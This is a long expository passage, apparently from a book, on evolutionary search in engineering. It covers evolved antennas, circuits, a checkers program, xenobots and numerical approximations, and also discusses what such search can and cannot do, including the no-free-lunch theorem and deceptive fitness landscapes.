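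The 2003 paper explains why the contractor's antenna missed the requirements. Besides the strict specification, the mission had issued a "desired" one, which asked for a stronger signal near the horizon. The managers were willing to accept an antenna that came closer to the desired specification, so the contractor designed for that. The evolutionary team's fitness function left out the desired values. Because the two antennas were designed to different specifications, the contractor's failure on the strict test is not much of a criticism of its human designers.

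The later measurements are better evidence. Each satellite carried two antennas, one on top and one underneath. On a mock-up of the satellite, Linden and colleagues measured an efficiency of 38 per cent with two helices, 80 per cent with one helix and one evolved antenna, and 93 per cent with two evolved antennas. The evolved design also did not need the phasing circuit that the helix required. The team estimated that the evolved antenna took about three person-months of work, compared with five for the helix. These results come from one comparison with one contractor. According to a note on Hornby and colleagues in a bibliography of genetic programming, NASA flew both the evolved and the traditional type.

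### Circuits that people had already patented

Koza's own group worked mainly on analogue electrical circuits, for which a designer has to choose how the parts connect and how large each should be. Their genotype was a tree of instructions that grew a circuit from a very simple initial circuit, much as the ST5 commands grew an antenna. The evaluator was SPICE, a standard circuit simulator. For a filter, which should pass some frequencies and block others, SPICE calculated the output at about a hundred frequencies, and the fitness function added up the errors. Populations reached several hundred thousand, so a run of a few dozen generations could test millions of circuits.

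The human comparators were inventors, most of them long dead. These are some of the matches that Koza lists, which also include a controller and a *sorting network*, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts items in order:

| Evolved design | Year evolved | Earlier US patent |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder-shaped filter | 1996 | George Campbell, 1917 |
| Darlington section of an amplifier | 1996 | Sidney Darlington, 1953 |
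| Sorting network for seven items, with 16 steps | 1997 | Daniel O'Connor and Raymond Nelson, 1962 |
| Elliptic filter | 1999 | Wilhelm Cauer, 1934 and 1936 |
| PID controller | 2000 | Albert Callender and Allan Stevenson, 1939 |

Some of the evolved designs would have infringed the patents if these had still been in force, but Koza reports that most did the same job in a new way. The classification involves some judgement. An earlier list, *36 Human-Competitive Results Produced by Genetic Programming*, includes 15 results that infringe or duplicate twentieth-century patents, while the abstract of a talk, *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming*, gives the number as 14, also out of 36.

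A patent office had judged each of these inventions new and useful, so reproducing them from a simulator and a list of components is an achievement, but it is not the same as outperforming people. By 1996 any electrical engineer could find Campbell's filter in a textbook, and the evolved version was little or no better than his. The six matches with twenty-first-century inventions in the earlier list are more impressive, because those inventors had modern knowledge and software.

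One item on Koza's list, a set of tuning rules for PID controllers, did outperform its competitors. These controllers, the most common kind in industry, correct a machine according to the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing, and engineers use tuning rules to decide how much weight to give each. In 2002 Keane, Koza and Streeter evolved rules that, in their own comparison, outperformed two standard sets, Ziegler–Nichols and Åström–Hägglund. They received a US patent in 2005, which confirms that the rules were new but not that they work better.

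Koza noticed that human-competitive results had grown in number and complexity roughly in line with computing power, and he predicted more as computers improved. This fits how the method works, because a faster computer can test more circuits in the same time without anyone learning more about circuits.

### A checkers player and some living machines

Kumar Chellapilla and David Fogel tested how well a program could learn checkers (draughts) if nobody told it how to play well. *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise* (2001) describes the resulting program, which became known as Blondie24 after the name it used online. The candidates were neural networks that assigned a value to each board position. Each genotype was a list of 5,046 connection weights, and mutation added a small random number to each weight.

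Chellapilla and Fogel evolved neural networks to play checkers. In each generation, fifteen networks each produced one offspring, and all thirty played five games against randomly chosen opponents from the same population. A network received 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −2 for a loss, and the fifteen with the highest scores survived. After 840 generations, or about 126,000 games, Chellapilla and Fogel entered the best network on a gaming website, where it played 165 games against people. It reached a rating of about 2046, which was just above the threshold for an expert and higher than the ratings of more than 99 per cent of the site's registered players.

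Blondie24 was compared with a large number of ordinary players. Much stronger players existed, as did a much stronger program, Chinook, from the University of Alberta, which had taken the world title in 1994 with the help of a library of openings and a huge database of endgames. The case for Blondie24 rests more on the A/I ratio. Chellapilla and Fogel supplied the rules, the difference in the number of pieces, and a network layout that divided the board into overlapping squares. They also supplied the conventional procedure that looks several moves ahead and uses the network only to value the positions it reaches. This lookahead is a powerful piece of human design, and a program that used it and only counted pieces in the positions it reached would already play a reasonable game.

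There was no human design for the *xenobots* to beat. In *A Scalable Pipeline for Designing Reconfigurable Organisms* (2020), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues evolved designs for bodies made of living cells from frog embryos. Each design was an arrangement of small cubes, each either passive skin or contracting heart muscle, and its fitness was the distance it travelled in a physics simulator. The search ran for months on a university supercomputer and produced thousands of designs. The team discarded those that stopped working when the simulated muscle contracted irregularly, and those that would be too hard to build. Blackiston then built some of the rest by hand under a microscope, using real cells to make bodies less than a millimetre across.

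Some of the designs moved roughly as the simulator had predicted. One walking design could no longer travel when the team turned it upside down, which suggests that its evolved shape caused the movement. The experiment shows that a blind search can find workable designs in a medium for which engineers have no established methods. We can't use it to say how much better the search was than human designers, because nobody had asked any to design a walking body from the same cells with the same simulator.

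### A shorter program for the exponential

The 2026 gold winner, Google's *AutoNumerics-Zero* (Real, Rossini and colleagues, 2023; final version 2026), has the clearest measurements. Computer hardware can add, subtract, multiply and divide, but it has to approximate a function such as 2^x by combining these operations. Mathematicians have worked on this problem for centuries, mostly looking for methods that can reach any accuracy if one adds enough terms. The Google team asked whether shorter programs exist if a fixed number of correct digits is enough.

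The genotype is a graph of operations, and every search starts from an empty program. A mutation inserts a random operation at a random place, deletes one, or reconnects an input at random. CMA-ES then adjusts the constants in each new program. The fitness has two parts, the number of operations and the accuracy, which the team defined as

a = −log₁₀(E)

where E is the largest error found over the range of inputs. Selection favours programs that no other program beats on both counts, and keeps them spread out between short, rough ones and long, accurate ones. The team ran between 100 and 10,000 processes for one to four days. They estimate that 100 modern high-end processors could reproduce the work.

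For 2^x the best program has ten operations. With its constants rounded, it is

2^x ≈ (1 + A/(u + B/u − C))⁸, where u = x + D/x

and A = 501.105, B = 15,141.98, C = 250.552 and D = 5,783.533. It works for x between 0 and 1, and a standard technique called range reduction extends it to all other values. Real and colleagues proved that its relative error stays below 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is 14 correct figures. The best earlier approximation with ten operations was less accurate by a factor of more than a million. The comparison was also tilted against the evolved programs, since the team used proven worst cases for these and only sampled the errors of the rivals.

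The rivals were Taylor series, Padé approximants (ratios of polynomials), Chebyshev polynomials, minimax approximations (which make the largest error as small as possible) and three continued fractions. These are strong standard methods, but they are not necessarily the best that a person could do with ten operations. The evolved formula turns out to contain two ideas that mathematicians know. Raising a number to the eighth power takes only three multiplications, by squaring three times, so the part in brackets has to approximate only 2^(x/8), which stays between 1 and 1.1 and is much easier. The bracket also resembles the identity

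e^z = 1 + 2/(coth(z/2) − 1)

where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. If the top and bottom of the fraction are multiplied by C, the number on top becomes 2C, and in the evolved program A does equal 2C to ten significant figures. Nobody gave the search this identity. A numerical analyst who had set out to save operations might have combined the same two ideas, however, and none of the rival methods that the team names ends with repeated squaring. The factor of a million is therefore the margin over standard methods, and the margin over a determined specialist is unknown.

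Real and colleagues tried something similar with another function, a modified Bessel function. The evolved program was accurate to 8.1 digits and used eight operations. The textbook method did much worse. A program the team designed by hand for this function came close, reaching 7.8 digits with nine operations, but it required careful thought about the function, whereas the evolutionary procedure was much more automatic.

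They also ran a version that rewarded programs for running fast on a particular type of Intel processor instead of for using few operations. Its best program for 2^x was more than three times as fast as the best rival, and at least 80 per cent faster on each of the other processors they tried. Much of this advantage came from the compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions, rather than from the mathematics. The evolved code happened to be written in a way that made the compiler translate it unusually, and the result ran faster. A person would have had to know the compiler's internal rules to do this deliberately.

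### What people supplied

Each of these searches depended on an evaluator that people had built, and usually on an encoding based on knowledge of the field. The ST5 team limited the search to a type of wire antenna they had experience with. They had adapted their tree of commands from earlier work on robots, and other researchers had developed the simulator. The three person-months exclude all this earlier work. The contractor also relied on earlier work, including antenna-design software, so the comparison was between two groups of experts who both used computers.

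Koza observes that many of the successes on his list used representations that engineers in the field already worked with. In *Designing an Evolutionary Strategizing Machine for Game Playing and Beyond*, Sipper, Azaria and colleagues evolved players for backgammon, chess endgames and a tank-fighting game. These players often beat human or human-based competitors, but only after the researchers had "imbued the evolutionary process with human intelligence".

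AutoNumerics-Zero probably has the highest A/I ratio of the cases here. In their award entry, Real and colleagues (2026) emphasise that the search used no existing examples and no mathematical rules beyond the basic operations. People supplied range reduction, the correct values that the evaluator checked each program against, and the proofs at the end, but this help would have been much the same for another function.

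### Simpler searches and missing failures

When an evolved design beats a human one, the simulator and the number of trials may explain the result, and a cruder search with the same simulator might have done just as well. Lohn and colleagues did not compare evolution with other search methods for ST5, because their aim was to deliver an antenna. On a later project, Linden and colleagues combined evolution with hill climbing to design an antenna for a communications satellite called TDRS-C. They began with about 150 evolutionary runs of up to 50,000 evaluations each. From the best antenna of each run they started a hill climber, which changes one design at random and keeps any improvement, for up to 100,000 evaluations. They then gave the best 23 antennas another 100,000 evaluations of hill climbing. If every run reached its limit, the hill climber used about 17 million evaluations and the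 evolutionary runs used 7.5 million. The final design exceeded the specification, but this result doesn't show how much the populations and crossover contributed.

Real and colleagues replaced selection with random search in one set of experiments, and in another they generated programs at random instead of mutating earlier ones. Both versions did worse than the full method. This is good evidence that accumulating small improvements mattered, but another method, such as reinforcement learning, might have found the same programs with less computation. The team say they chose evolution mainly because it was simple.

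It is harder to find out how often evolutionary search fails. Koza's 76 results are the successes he knew of, and there is no corresponding list of genetic programming projects that failed. His list shows that the method can match people in many fields, but an engineer can't use it to work out the chance of success on a new problem. The success rate is also unclear within single projects. The ST5 team built the best antennas from numerous runs but did no statistical sampling across the runs. For TDRS-C, only one of the 23 finalists exceeded the specification, although most of the others came very close.

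Real and colleagues handled this better than most. They picked their target functions in advance, didn't tune the method to each one, and reported every result. One target was the error function, which is common in statistics. The evolved programs were more concise at low accuracy, but Padé approximants, a nineteenth-century method, did better at higher accuracy. The award entry describes the successes with the exponential, Airy and Bessel functions but omits the error function.

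## Does anything in the process understand the problem?

Some evolved products are harder to read than the formula for 2^x. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved an electronic circuit that performed its task almost perfectly, but he could not explain how it worked.

### A circuit that tells two tones apart

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits into it. His had 64 × 64 cells, each able to perform a simple logical operation on signals from its neighbours. He let the search use only one corner of 10 × 10 cells. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

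Many people thought distinguishing the two tones was impossible in this corner of the chip. It had no clock or capacitor to time the signal, either of which would have made the task trivial. Each cell reacts in less than five nanoseconds, while a cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times longer.

Each of the 50 genotypes in the population was a string of 1,800 bits that set the connections and operations of the hundred cells. A desktop computer loaded each candidate onto the real chip rather than a simulator, played ten half-second tones in random order, and measured the average output voltage during each. Fitness was essentially the difference between the average output for one tone and the average for the other. Each test took about five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

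He had to design the score carefully. An earlier version, which recorded only whether the output was above or below the chip's digital threshold, failed because it gave no credit for small improvements. He also had to calibrate the measurements so that a circuit that just passed its input to its output would score zero. Without this, a slight bias in the measuring equipment gave such circuits a small reward, and the population got stuck on them.

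The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever its input. After 220 generations the best one more or less copied its input. By generation 1,400 the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. Thompson writes that some of the later waveforms would look absurd to a digital designer. The output looked right on an oscilloscope by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

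Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered by holding cells at constant values and undoing any change that made the circuit perform worse. The final circuit used only 32 of the hundred cells. Several of those 32 had no connected path to the output. Holding one of them constant made the circuit perform much worse, even though that cell's output was not connected to anything. He suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

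The circuit also depended on its surroundings. During the run the chip had stayed within about 5 °C of 31 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones began to flicker. When he loaded the best circuit into a different corner of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7 per cent. It also did worse on another chip of the same model, as Thompson and Paul Layzell reported three years later in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*.

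Newer chips have the same problem. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) evolved a circuit to produce pulses at a set rate and copied it to three other chips of the same make and model. Two gave no output, and the third pulsed at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output died, though normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. A simple oscillator the team designed by hand also varied from chip to chip, but only between about 9.4 and 9.9 MHz.

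### An oscillator that worked as a radio

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a stranger result from 2002 or shortly before. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, with a frequency of 25 kHz. He gave the search ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation gave the search nowhere to start. Layzell therefore rewarded any output, even noise:

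fitness = a + k × (f_min/f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, and k is a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket is largest when f equals the target frequency. At 60 Hz or below, a circuit scored only a, so that it gained nothing from picking up mains hum.

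Ten of the twenty runs produced working oscillators, within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but on an oscilloscope they showed only a weak signal with a rapidly changing frequency. They were amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. These waves were steady enough during the two milliseconds of each test to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

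Bird and Layzell argue that such a device is "epistemically autonomous", because the device, not the experimenter, determines which features of the surroundings act as signals. In a simulation, the programmer has to specify in advance every way the environment can affect a circuit, and few would think to include radio emissions from a nearby computer. This is a good argument that the circuit had acquired a new sensor, but it is weaker support for their suggestion that the circuit determined its own "knowledge of" the world. The circuit amplified whatever reached its aerial, and it was Bird and Layzell who inferred that the signal came from a computer.

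### Who passes the tests?

The search, the circuit and the engineer do very differently on the three tests of understanding: explanation, prediction under changed conditions, and transfer to new cases.

Thompson's search stored fifty strings of bits and their scores, but nothing that explained why one string scored better than another. It could find out how the circuits would behave at 43 °C only by testing them on a hot chip. The evidence on transfer is less clear, because the population did contain something useful for a slightly different problem. When Thompson moved the whole final population to a new corner of the chip, one circuit that had not been the best in the old corner came within 0.1 per cent of perfect fitness. The search produced a perfect circuit after another hundred generations, compared with about four thousand in the original run.

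The circuit doesn't explain anything either, but it did handle inputs that the search had never tested. It gave a steady 5 volts for every frequency above about 4.5 kHz and 0 for every frequency below about 1.6 kHz. Thompson cautiously calls this generalisation. It is narrow, because the circuit responds to pulse length but contains nothing that represents temperature, for example, or could correct for it.

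Thompson could explain why the search had found such a design. Logic gates are groups of transistors, and no rule made the search use them digitally. He expected the circuit to depend on temperature, since it had nothing to measure time with except the physical behaviour of its parts. As a remedy, he proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. But he understood the search much better than the circuit it produced, and could not explain how that circuit told the tones apart.

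### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would accept that a process without understanding can produce a competent circuit. The title of his paper *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”* (Dennett, 2009) comes from Robert MacKenzie, a hostile critic of Darwin writing in 1868. Dennett quotes MacKenzie's complaint that, according to Darwin, one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it, and "Absolute Ignorance" could take the place of absolute wisdom. Dennett thinks MacKenzie described the theory correctly and was wrong only to find it absurd.

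Dennett also cites Alan Turing's work. Before computers, people who did calculations for a living had to understand arithmetic, and Turing showed that a machine could do the same work by following steps that require no understanding. Dennett calls what Darwin and Turing discovered *competence without comprehension*. He told Big Think that comprehension is an effect of having many competences, although people usually regard it as their source.

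The first half of this fits Thompson's experiment well, since no stage of the search needed knowledge of circuits. The second half is more controversial. If comprehension is built up from competences, there may be no sharp line between a system that performs well and one that understands, and Dennett's slogan doesn't specify how much competence is enough. A critic could accept that evolution designs things without understanding but deny that adding more competence would ever amount to understanding.

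Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made a similar point about evolution in a series of essays in 2007 and 2008. He treats natural selection as a real optimiser that has no mind. It never looks ahead, and each change has to pay off when it occurs, so a person who tries to predict its results by imagining a wise designer will often be wrong. He also proposed a measure of optimisation that can be applied to minds and mindless processes alike:

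optimisation in bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

A search that solves OneMax with 100 bits finds the single best of 2^100 strings, which amounts to 100 bits of optimisation. A person who writes down a hundred ones achieves the same amount. The measure can therefore show that a process is a powerful optimiser, but not whether it understands what it is doing.

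Abram Demski thinks this notion of an optimiser covers two different things. In *Selection vs Control* he distinguishes *selection*, in which a process can try candidates, compare them and go back, from *control*, in which it can steer only one course of events. *Control vs Selection*, a later essay by another writer, illustrates the difference with two ways of reaching a target. A heat-seeking missile is an example of control, since it keeps turning towards more heat and cannot start again. Selection would be like teleporting to any point and back, so that you could visit many places before choosing one.

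Evolutionary search is plainly selection, while Thompson's finished circuit is closer to control, because it has to deal with each pulse as it arrives. The search can do without a model partly because it is selection. Testing a bad candidate takes five seconds, and the next one starts afresh. Someone with a single attempt and no useful feedback along the way would have to predict the result. But selection and understanding can also go together. *Control vs Selection* adds that much of selection can happen in the optimiser's mind, as when an architect compares several sketches and builds only one. Her candidates are imaginary, and she scores them using her knowledge of buildings. Demski's distinction therefore shows that evolutionary search can work without understanding, but not that all selection does.

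### Can evolution learn?

Richard Watson, a computer scientist, and Eörs Szathmáry, a biologist, argue in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that evolution is more like a learner than the word "blind" suggests. Part of their case is mathematical. If parents reproduce in proportion to their fitness, the share p of the population that belongs to a type with fitness f changes as follows:

new p = p × f/f̄

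where f̄ is the average fitness. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing one's beliefs in the light of evidence, has the same form. There p is the probability of a hypothesis, f the probability that the hypothesis gave to the evidence, and f̄ the overall probability of the evidence. The four starting strings of the 8-bit example, with fitness 3, 4, 2 and 5, each make up a quarter of their population. After selection, their expected shares are 3/14, 4/14, 2/14 and 5/14. A scientist who began with four equally likely hypotheses, and saw evidence to which they gave probabilities in those proportions, would end with exactly the same numbers.

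The equation shows that selection gathers information about which types do well, but not that the population believes anything. The scientist can use her probabilities to predict the next observation, whereas the population has only the new proportions.

Watson and Szathmáry's more interesting argument is about how organisms develop. Genes switch other genes on and off, and mutations can alter these connections. Suppose selection repeatedly favours animals whose left and right legs are the same length. A mutation that makes one gene control the length of both legs will tend to spread, and a single mutation can then lengthen both. Mutations are still random, but earlier selection has changed the effects they are likely to have on the body. Watson and Szathmáry argue that selection can change the connections between genes in the same way that learning changes those in a simple neural network,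 where links between units that are active together grow stronger. Such a network can recall patterns it was trained on and produce new combinations with the same regularities. Evolution could likewise become better at producing useful variation without any foresight.

Biologists have good evidence that development shapes variation like this. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, describe an experiment in which a change to the pathways that control eye development made fruit flies grow fairly complete eye-like structures on their wings. The mechanism for building an eye already existed, so a small change could activate it elsewhere. They also point out that most genetic algorithms have nothing comparable and just tune a structure that the programmer has fixed in advance. Only a small class of methods, those with *indirect encodings*,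 uses a genotype that works more like instructions for development. The twelve coordinates in one version of the ST5 antenna search leave almost no room for this sort of learning, while the tree of commands in the other version leaves a little more.

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, had already asked what evolution can learn and how fast. In *Evolvability* (2009) he treats an organism as a rule r that gives an answer, +1 or −1, to every situation x. An ideal rule f gives the best answer to each. The organism's performance is

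Perf(r) = average of f(x) × r(x)

over the situations it is likely to meet. This is 1 if every answer is right and 0 if the organism does no better than guessing. Valiant calls a class of ideal rules evolvable if mutation and selection can reach nearly perfect performance for any rule in the class within feasible limits. The number of generations, the size of the population and the number of situations sampled must all grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The main restriction is that selection responds only to overall performance, and never sees which situations a rule got wrong.

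This makes evolution a limited kind of machine learning. When every combination of signals is equally likely, rules of the form "act if all of these signals are present" are evolvable, but parity rules, which depend on whether an odd or an even number of certain signals are present, are not. Two different parity rules then agree on exactly half of all situations, so every wrong parity rule scores 0, even one that differs from the ideal rule by a single signal. The score therefore can't show which changes bring a rule closer to the ideal. A learner that can see individual examples can easily find the right rule by treating each example as an equation. With 100 signals, it usually needs little more than a hundred examples.

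Valiant's definition includes some ability to handle new cases, because a rule's performance covers situations the organism hasn't met, as long as they come from the same distribution as those it has. Thompson's circuit fits this pattern, since it worked at untested frequencies within the familiar range of temperatures but faltered outside that range. A system can therefore learn in Valiant's sense and still fail the test of prediction under changed conditions.

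### Is the population itself a model?

These results support a serious objection to the claim that nothing in the search understands the problem. After thousands of generations, the population contains much information that it lacked at the start, and the encoding may have come to favour useful changes. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) write that evolution lacks human foresight and intention, but that the structure of genomes can become biased towards variation with more creative potential. CMA-ES explicitly stores information about the local landscape. If such information makes good candidates more likely, and helps when the problem changes a little, then it does much of what a model does. We also credit people with understanding without requiring their brains to contain a written theory.

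The usual reply is that information about a thing is not the same as a model of it. A key carries information about its lock, and a locksmith could work out the shape of the lock from the key. But the key can't be used to predict what would happen if someone changed one of the pins. A model makes such predictions possible. For example, an engineer who learns that a chip will have to run at 60 °C can reject some designs before building any. In Thompson's experiment, that requirement could influence the population only through the score, after somebody had heated the chip.

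This reply seems right for Thompson's search and for most classical evolutionary algorithms. The quick recovery in the new corner of the chip can be explained without assuming the search had a model, because the two corners were physically almost the same and the population already held circuits that nearly worked there. The reply is less convincing for natural evolution, or for a search with a rich indirect encoding. After such a system has evolved on many related problems, its random mutations may produce suitable candidates for the next one before anyone scores them. That is at least weak prediction, and it is real transfer. It still involves no explanation, and it would fail if the new problem lacked the regularities of the old ones. Whether to call it understanding depends mostly on how much weight one gives to explanation.

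One could also count the engineers and their simulator as part of the search, but the understanding would still come from people. When a language model proposes the variations, it uses knowledge from its training, so the question of whether part of the search understands the problem arises there too.

### Why evolved products are hard to read

Engineers can usually explain their designs because they had to understand them to make them. They divide a system into parts, limit how the parts can affect each other, and then treat each part as a unit in something larger. Thompson points out that designing his circuit on paper would have required equations for the electrical behaviour of every piece of metal and silicon in it, all at once. The search didn't need the equations, because it only had to test the circuit as a whole. The score didn't reward a tidy arrangement of parts, and the resulting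 circuit was a tangle of feedback loops.

Measuring an evolved circuit can also change how it behaves. In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that used his oscilloscope as a path to earth and stopped working when he unplugged it. Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Even the ones that worked as intended were hard to explain. Replacing their transistors with nominally identical ones changed their frequency by up to 30 per cent, and a simulation that included all the stray electrical effects Layzell expected did not oscillate at all. He could not probe the inside of the programmable switches, which almost certainly affected how the circuits behaved.

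How well people can understand an evolved design depends largely on the medium and encoding. People can study a formula with ten operations, and a bent wire obeys equations that antenna engineers know well. An engineer can also restrict the search to familiar kinds of circuit. Bird and Layzell accept that this makes the results more transparent, but it also rules out the unusual designs that made them want to use evolution.

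Neural networks have a similar problem, although people usually train them by gradient descent, which calculates a direction of improvement instead of relying on blind variation. Erden and Faltings describe what these networks learn as mostly incomprehensible, partly because each unit can respond to hundreds or thousands of inputs. Elmore, in *AI is found, not designed*, argues that engineers build the process that finds an AI system, not the system itself, so they can find one without knowing what it can do. She calls natural selection and gradient descent basically the same process. That goes too far if she means they search equally efficiently, but her point about legibility requires only that both select a product for how well it performs.

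Being unable to explain how an evolved product works is not evidence that it has a mind. Inman Harvey, a colleague of Thompson's at Sussex, suggested to Discover magazine that people would be more inclined to attribute consciousness to an evolved robot because they could not analyse how it worked. Thompson disagreed. His own circuit is a reason for caution, since it baffled people for years even though it only sorted two tones.

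### What later analysis recovered

Thompson and Layzell returned to the tone circuit in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* and explained much of it. They drew it as an ordinary logic diagram and noticed that whenever the input went high, the feedback loops in most of the circuit should settle into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds. Their measurements were consistent with this. Power consumption fell to its resting level, and a detector they built on the chip to catch very short pulses detected none in the loops.

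This made the circuit look even more puzzling. It apparently did nothing while the input was high, and its output changed only within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling. Yet by then it had somehow detected whether the input had been high for 0.5 or 0.05 milliseconds.

They then searched the record of the run for the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, this circuit oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on the pulse's length. One part of the final circuit still oscillated in a similar way for about the first 100 nanoseconds, and the other parts turned this oscillation into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell could reproduce this conversion in a simulation. They could also explain the unconnected cells, which lay beside or on the paths that carried the oscillating signal and slightly altered its delay.

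They never found out for certain how the length of the pulse affected the oscillation. Their best guess was that a tiny unintended capacitance somewhere in the chip slowly charged or discharged while the input was high. Neither a version made from separate chips nor a full simulation worked, so the effect probably depended on some physical detail of the original hardware.

Thompson and Layzell's partial explanation let them predict that the circuit would go on working, even though they did not know exactly how it measured time. The search had tested each circuit for only five seconds at a time, so these tests could not have detected a fault that appeared after a week of normal operation. But the logic diagram showed that the circuit returned to the same fixed state every time the input went high, a thousand or more times a second. An error was therefore very unlikely to build up from one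 cycle to the next.

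## What can evolutionary search not do, and what does it cost?

Thompson's search ran about 250,000 tests of five seconds each, so evolving a circuit to tell two tones apart took two weeks of continuous testing. He could wait that long, and small improvements raised the score often enough to guide the search. On many problems, each test takes far longer. On others, the score gives no guidance or leads the search in the wrong direction, and a faster computer hardly helps.

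### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search algorithms perform equally well if one averages over every possible problem. Their *no-free-lunch theorem* concerns a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. Let f be a function that gives each candidate a score, and let A and B be any two algorithms that never test the same candidate twice. Then for any number of tests m and any sequence of scores s,

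Σ P(s | f, m, A) = Σ P(s | f, m, B)

where each sum runs over every possible f, and P is the probability that the algorithm's first m tests return exactly the scores s.

To see why, suppose there are three candidates, each scoring 0 or 1, and the aim is to find one that scores 1. There are eight possible functions. Whichever candidate an algorithm tests first, it scores 1 in four of them. The second test succeeds in two of the remaining four and the third in one, and in the last function no candidate scores 1. A cleverer order changes which functions take one, two or three tests, but not how many functions take each number. An algorithm that deliberately moved towards worse scores would do just as well on average.

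The theorem rules out a best optimiser for all problems. It also qualifies Eiben and Smith's remark that evolutionary algorithms make no explicit assumptions, because the algorithms implicitly assume that similar candidates tend to have similar scores. Averaged over all functions, the single-parent algorithm is slightly worse than working down a list of candidates. With 100 bits, about 37 per cent of its copies have no mutations, so it wastes those trials on a string it has already scored.

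But nobody needs to solve all possible problems. The average in the no-free-lunch theorem gives every function equal weight, and almost all functions are tables of random scores. For strings of 100 bits, a typical function has no description shorter than a list of 2^100 scores, which no computer could store. Any fitness function that somebody has managed to write as a program is therefore very unusual. *Free Lunch or No Free Lunch* (2012) points out that the theorem need not hold for a subset of problems, and most people care only about a subset. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* derives the exact conditions under which the theorem holds when some problems are more likely than others, and concludes that one can't expect real problems to meet them. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), the theorem fails when the candidates are real numbers,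 except in a few extreme cases.

So the theorem gives no reason to expect evolutionary search to fail on antennas. But it means success with antennas is evidence about other problems only if they have a similar structure.

### Three landscapes that defeat the search

The simplest bad landscape is a *needle in a haystack*, where one string scores 1 and every other string scores 0. With 20 bits there are about a million strings, so random guessing takes about a million trials on average, and mutation and selection can't improve on that. Each extra bit doubles the average number of trials. The single-parent algorithm needs only about 130 trials for OneMax with 20 bits. Layzell would have faced something close to a needle in a haystack if he had rewarded his circuits only for oscillating.

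A *jump* landscape gives good guidance until just before the end. Take strings of 100 bits and let the score rise with the number of 1s up to 100 − k. Strings with more 1s than that score badly, except for the complete row of 1s, which scores best of all. The single-parent algorithm quickly climbs to 100 − k and then gets stuck, because correcting some of the remaining bits makes the score worse. It has to correct all k in one mutation and leave the rest alone. For a string of n bits the chance of this is

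(1/n)^k × (1 − 1/n)^(n−k) ≥ 1/(en^k)

so the wait is at most en^k trials on average. For n = 100 it comes to:

| Bits that must change together | Average trials | Time at 1,000 trials per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27,000 | 27 seconds |
| 3 | 2.7 million | 44 minutes |
| 4 | 260 million | 3 days |
| 5 | 26 billion | 10 months |

A programmer who knew that k was 3 could cut the wait to about 710,000 trials by raising the mutation rate to three flips per string. Crossover may also help. If two parents are each missing three 1s in different places, and the program takes each bit at random from one parent or the other, the child has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six places right. But this requires the population to still contain two such different parents.

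Engineering problems can have gaps like this. For example, a new component may improve a circuit only if two existing ones change value at the same time. An engineer who knows how the components interact can make all three changes at once.

The third landscape is *deceptive*, meaning that the score leads away from the best solution. Suppose a string of 20 bits scores one point for every 0, except that the string of all 1s scores 21. Selection removes the 1s until only 0s are left, with a score of 20. To improve on that, a mutation must flip all 20 bits at once. This happens with probability (1/20)^20, so the average wait is about 10^26 trials, or 10^20 times as long as guessing at random. The search still looks successful to the user, because the score climbs from about 10 to 20 before it stops.

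Methods that preserve variety can sometimes get round this. If MAP-Elites had one cell for each number of 1s, it would keep a string with eleven 1s, another with twelve, and so on, and would normally reach the full row within a few thousand trials. But the user would have to think of sorting the strings by their number of 1s, even though the score steers the search away from 1s.

### What the evaluations cost

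Even on a helpful landscape, the computing time a search needs is roughly the number of evaluations multiplied by the time each one takes. Suppose an engineer wants to evolve the shape of a car body, and simulating the airflow around one design takes a computer two hours. A population of 100 over 200 generations needs 20,000 simulations, or 40,000 hours of computing. That would take one computer over four and a half years and, at $3 an hour, cost $120,000. A hundred computers could finish in 400 hours, about 17 days, but a thousand would be no faster, because each generation has only 100 designs to simulate and has to wait for the scores of the one before.

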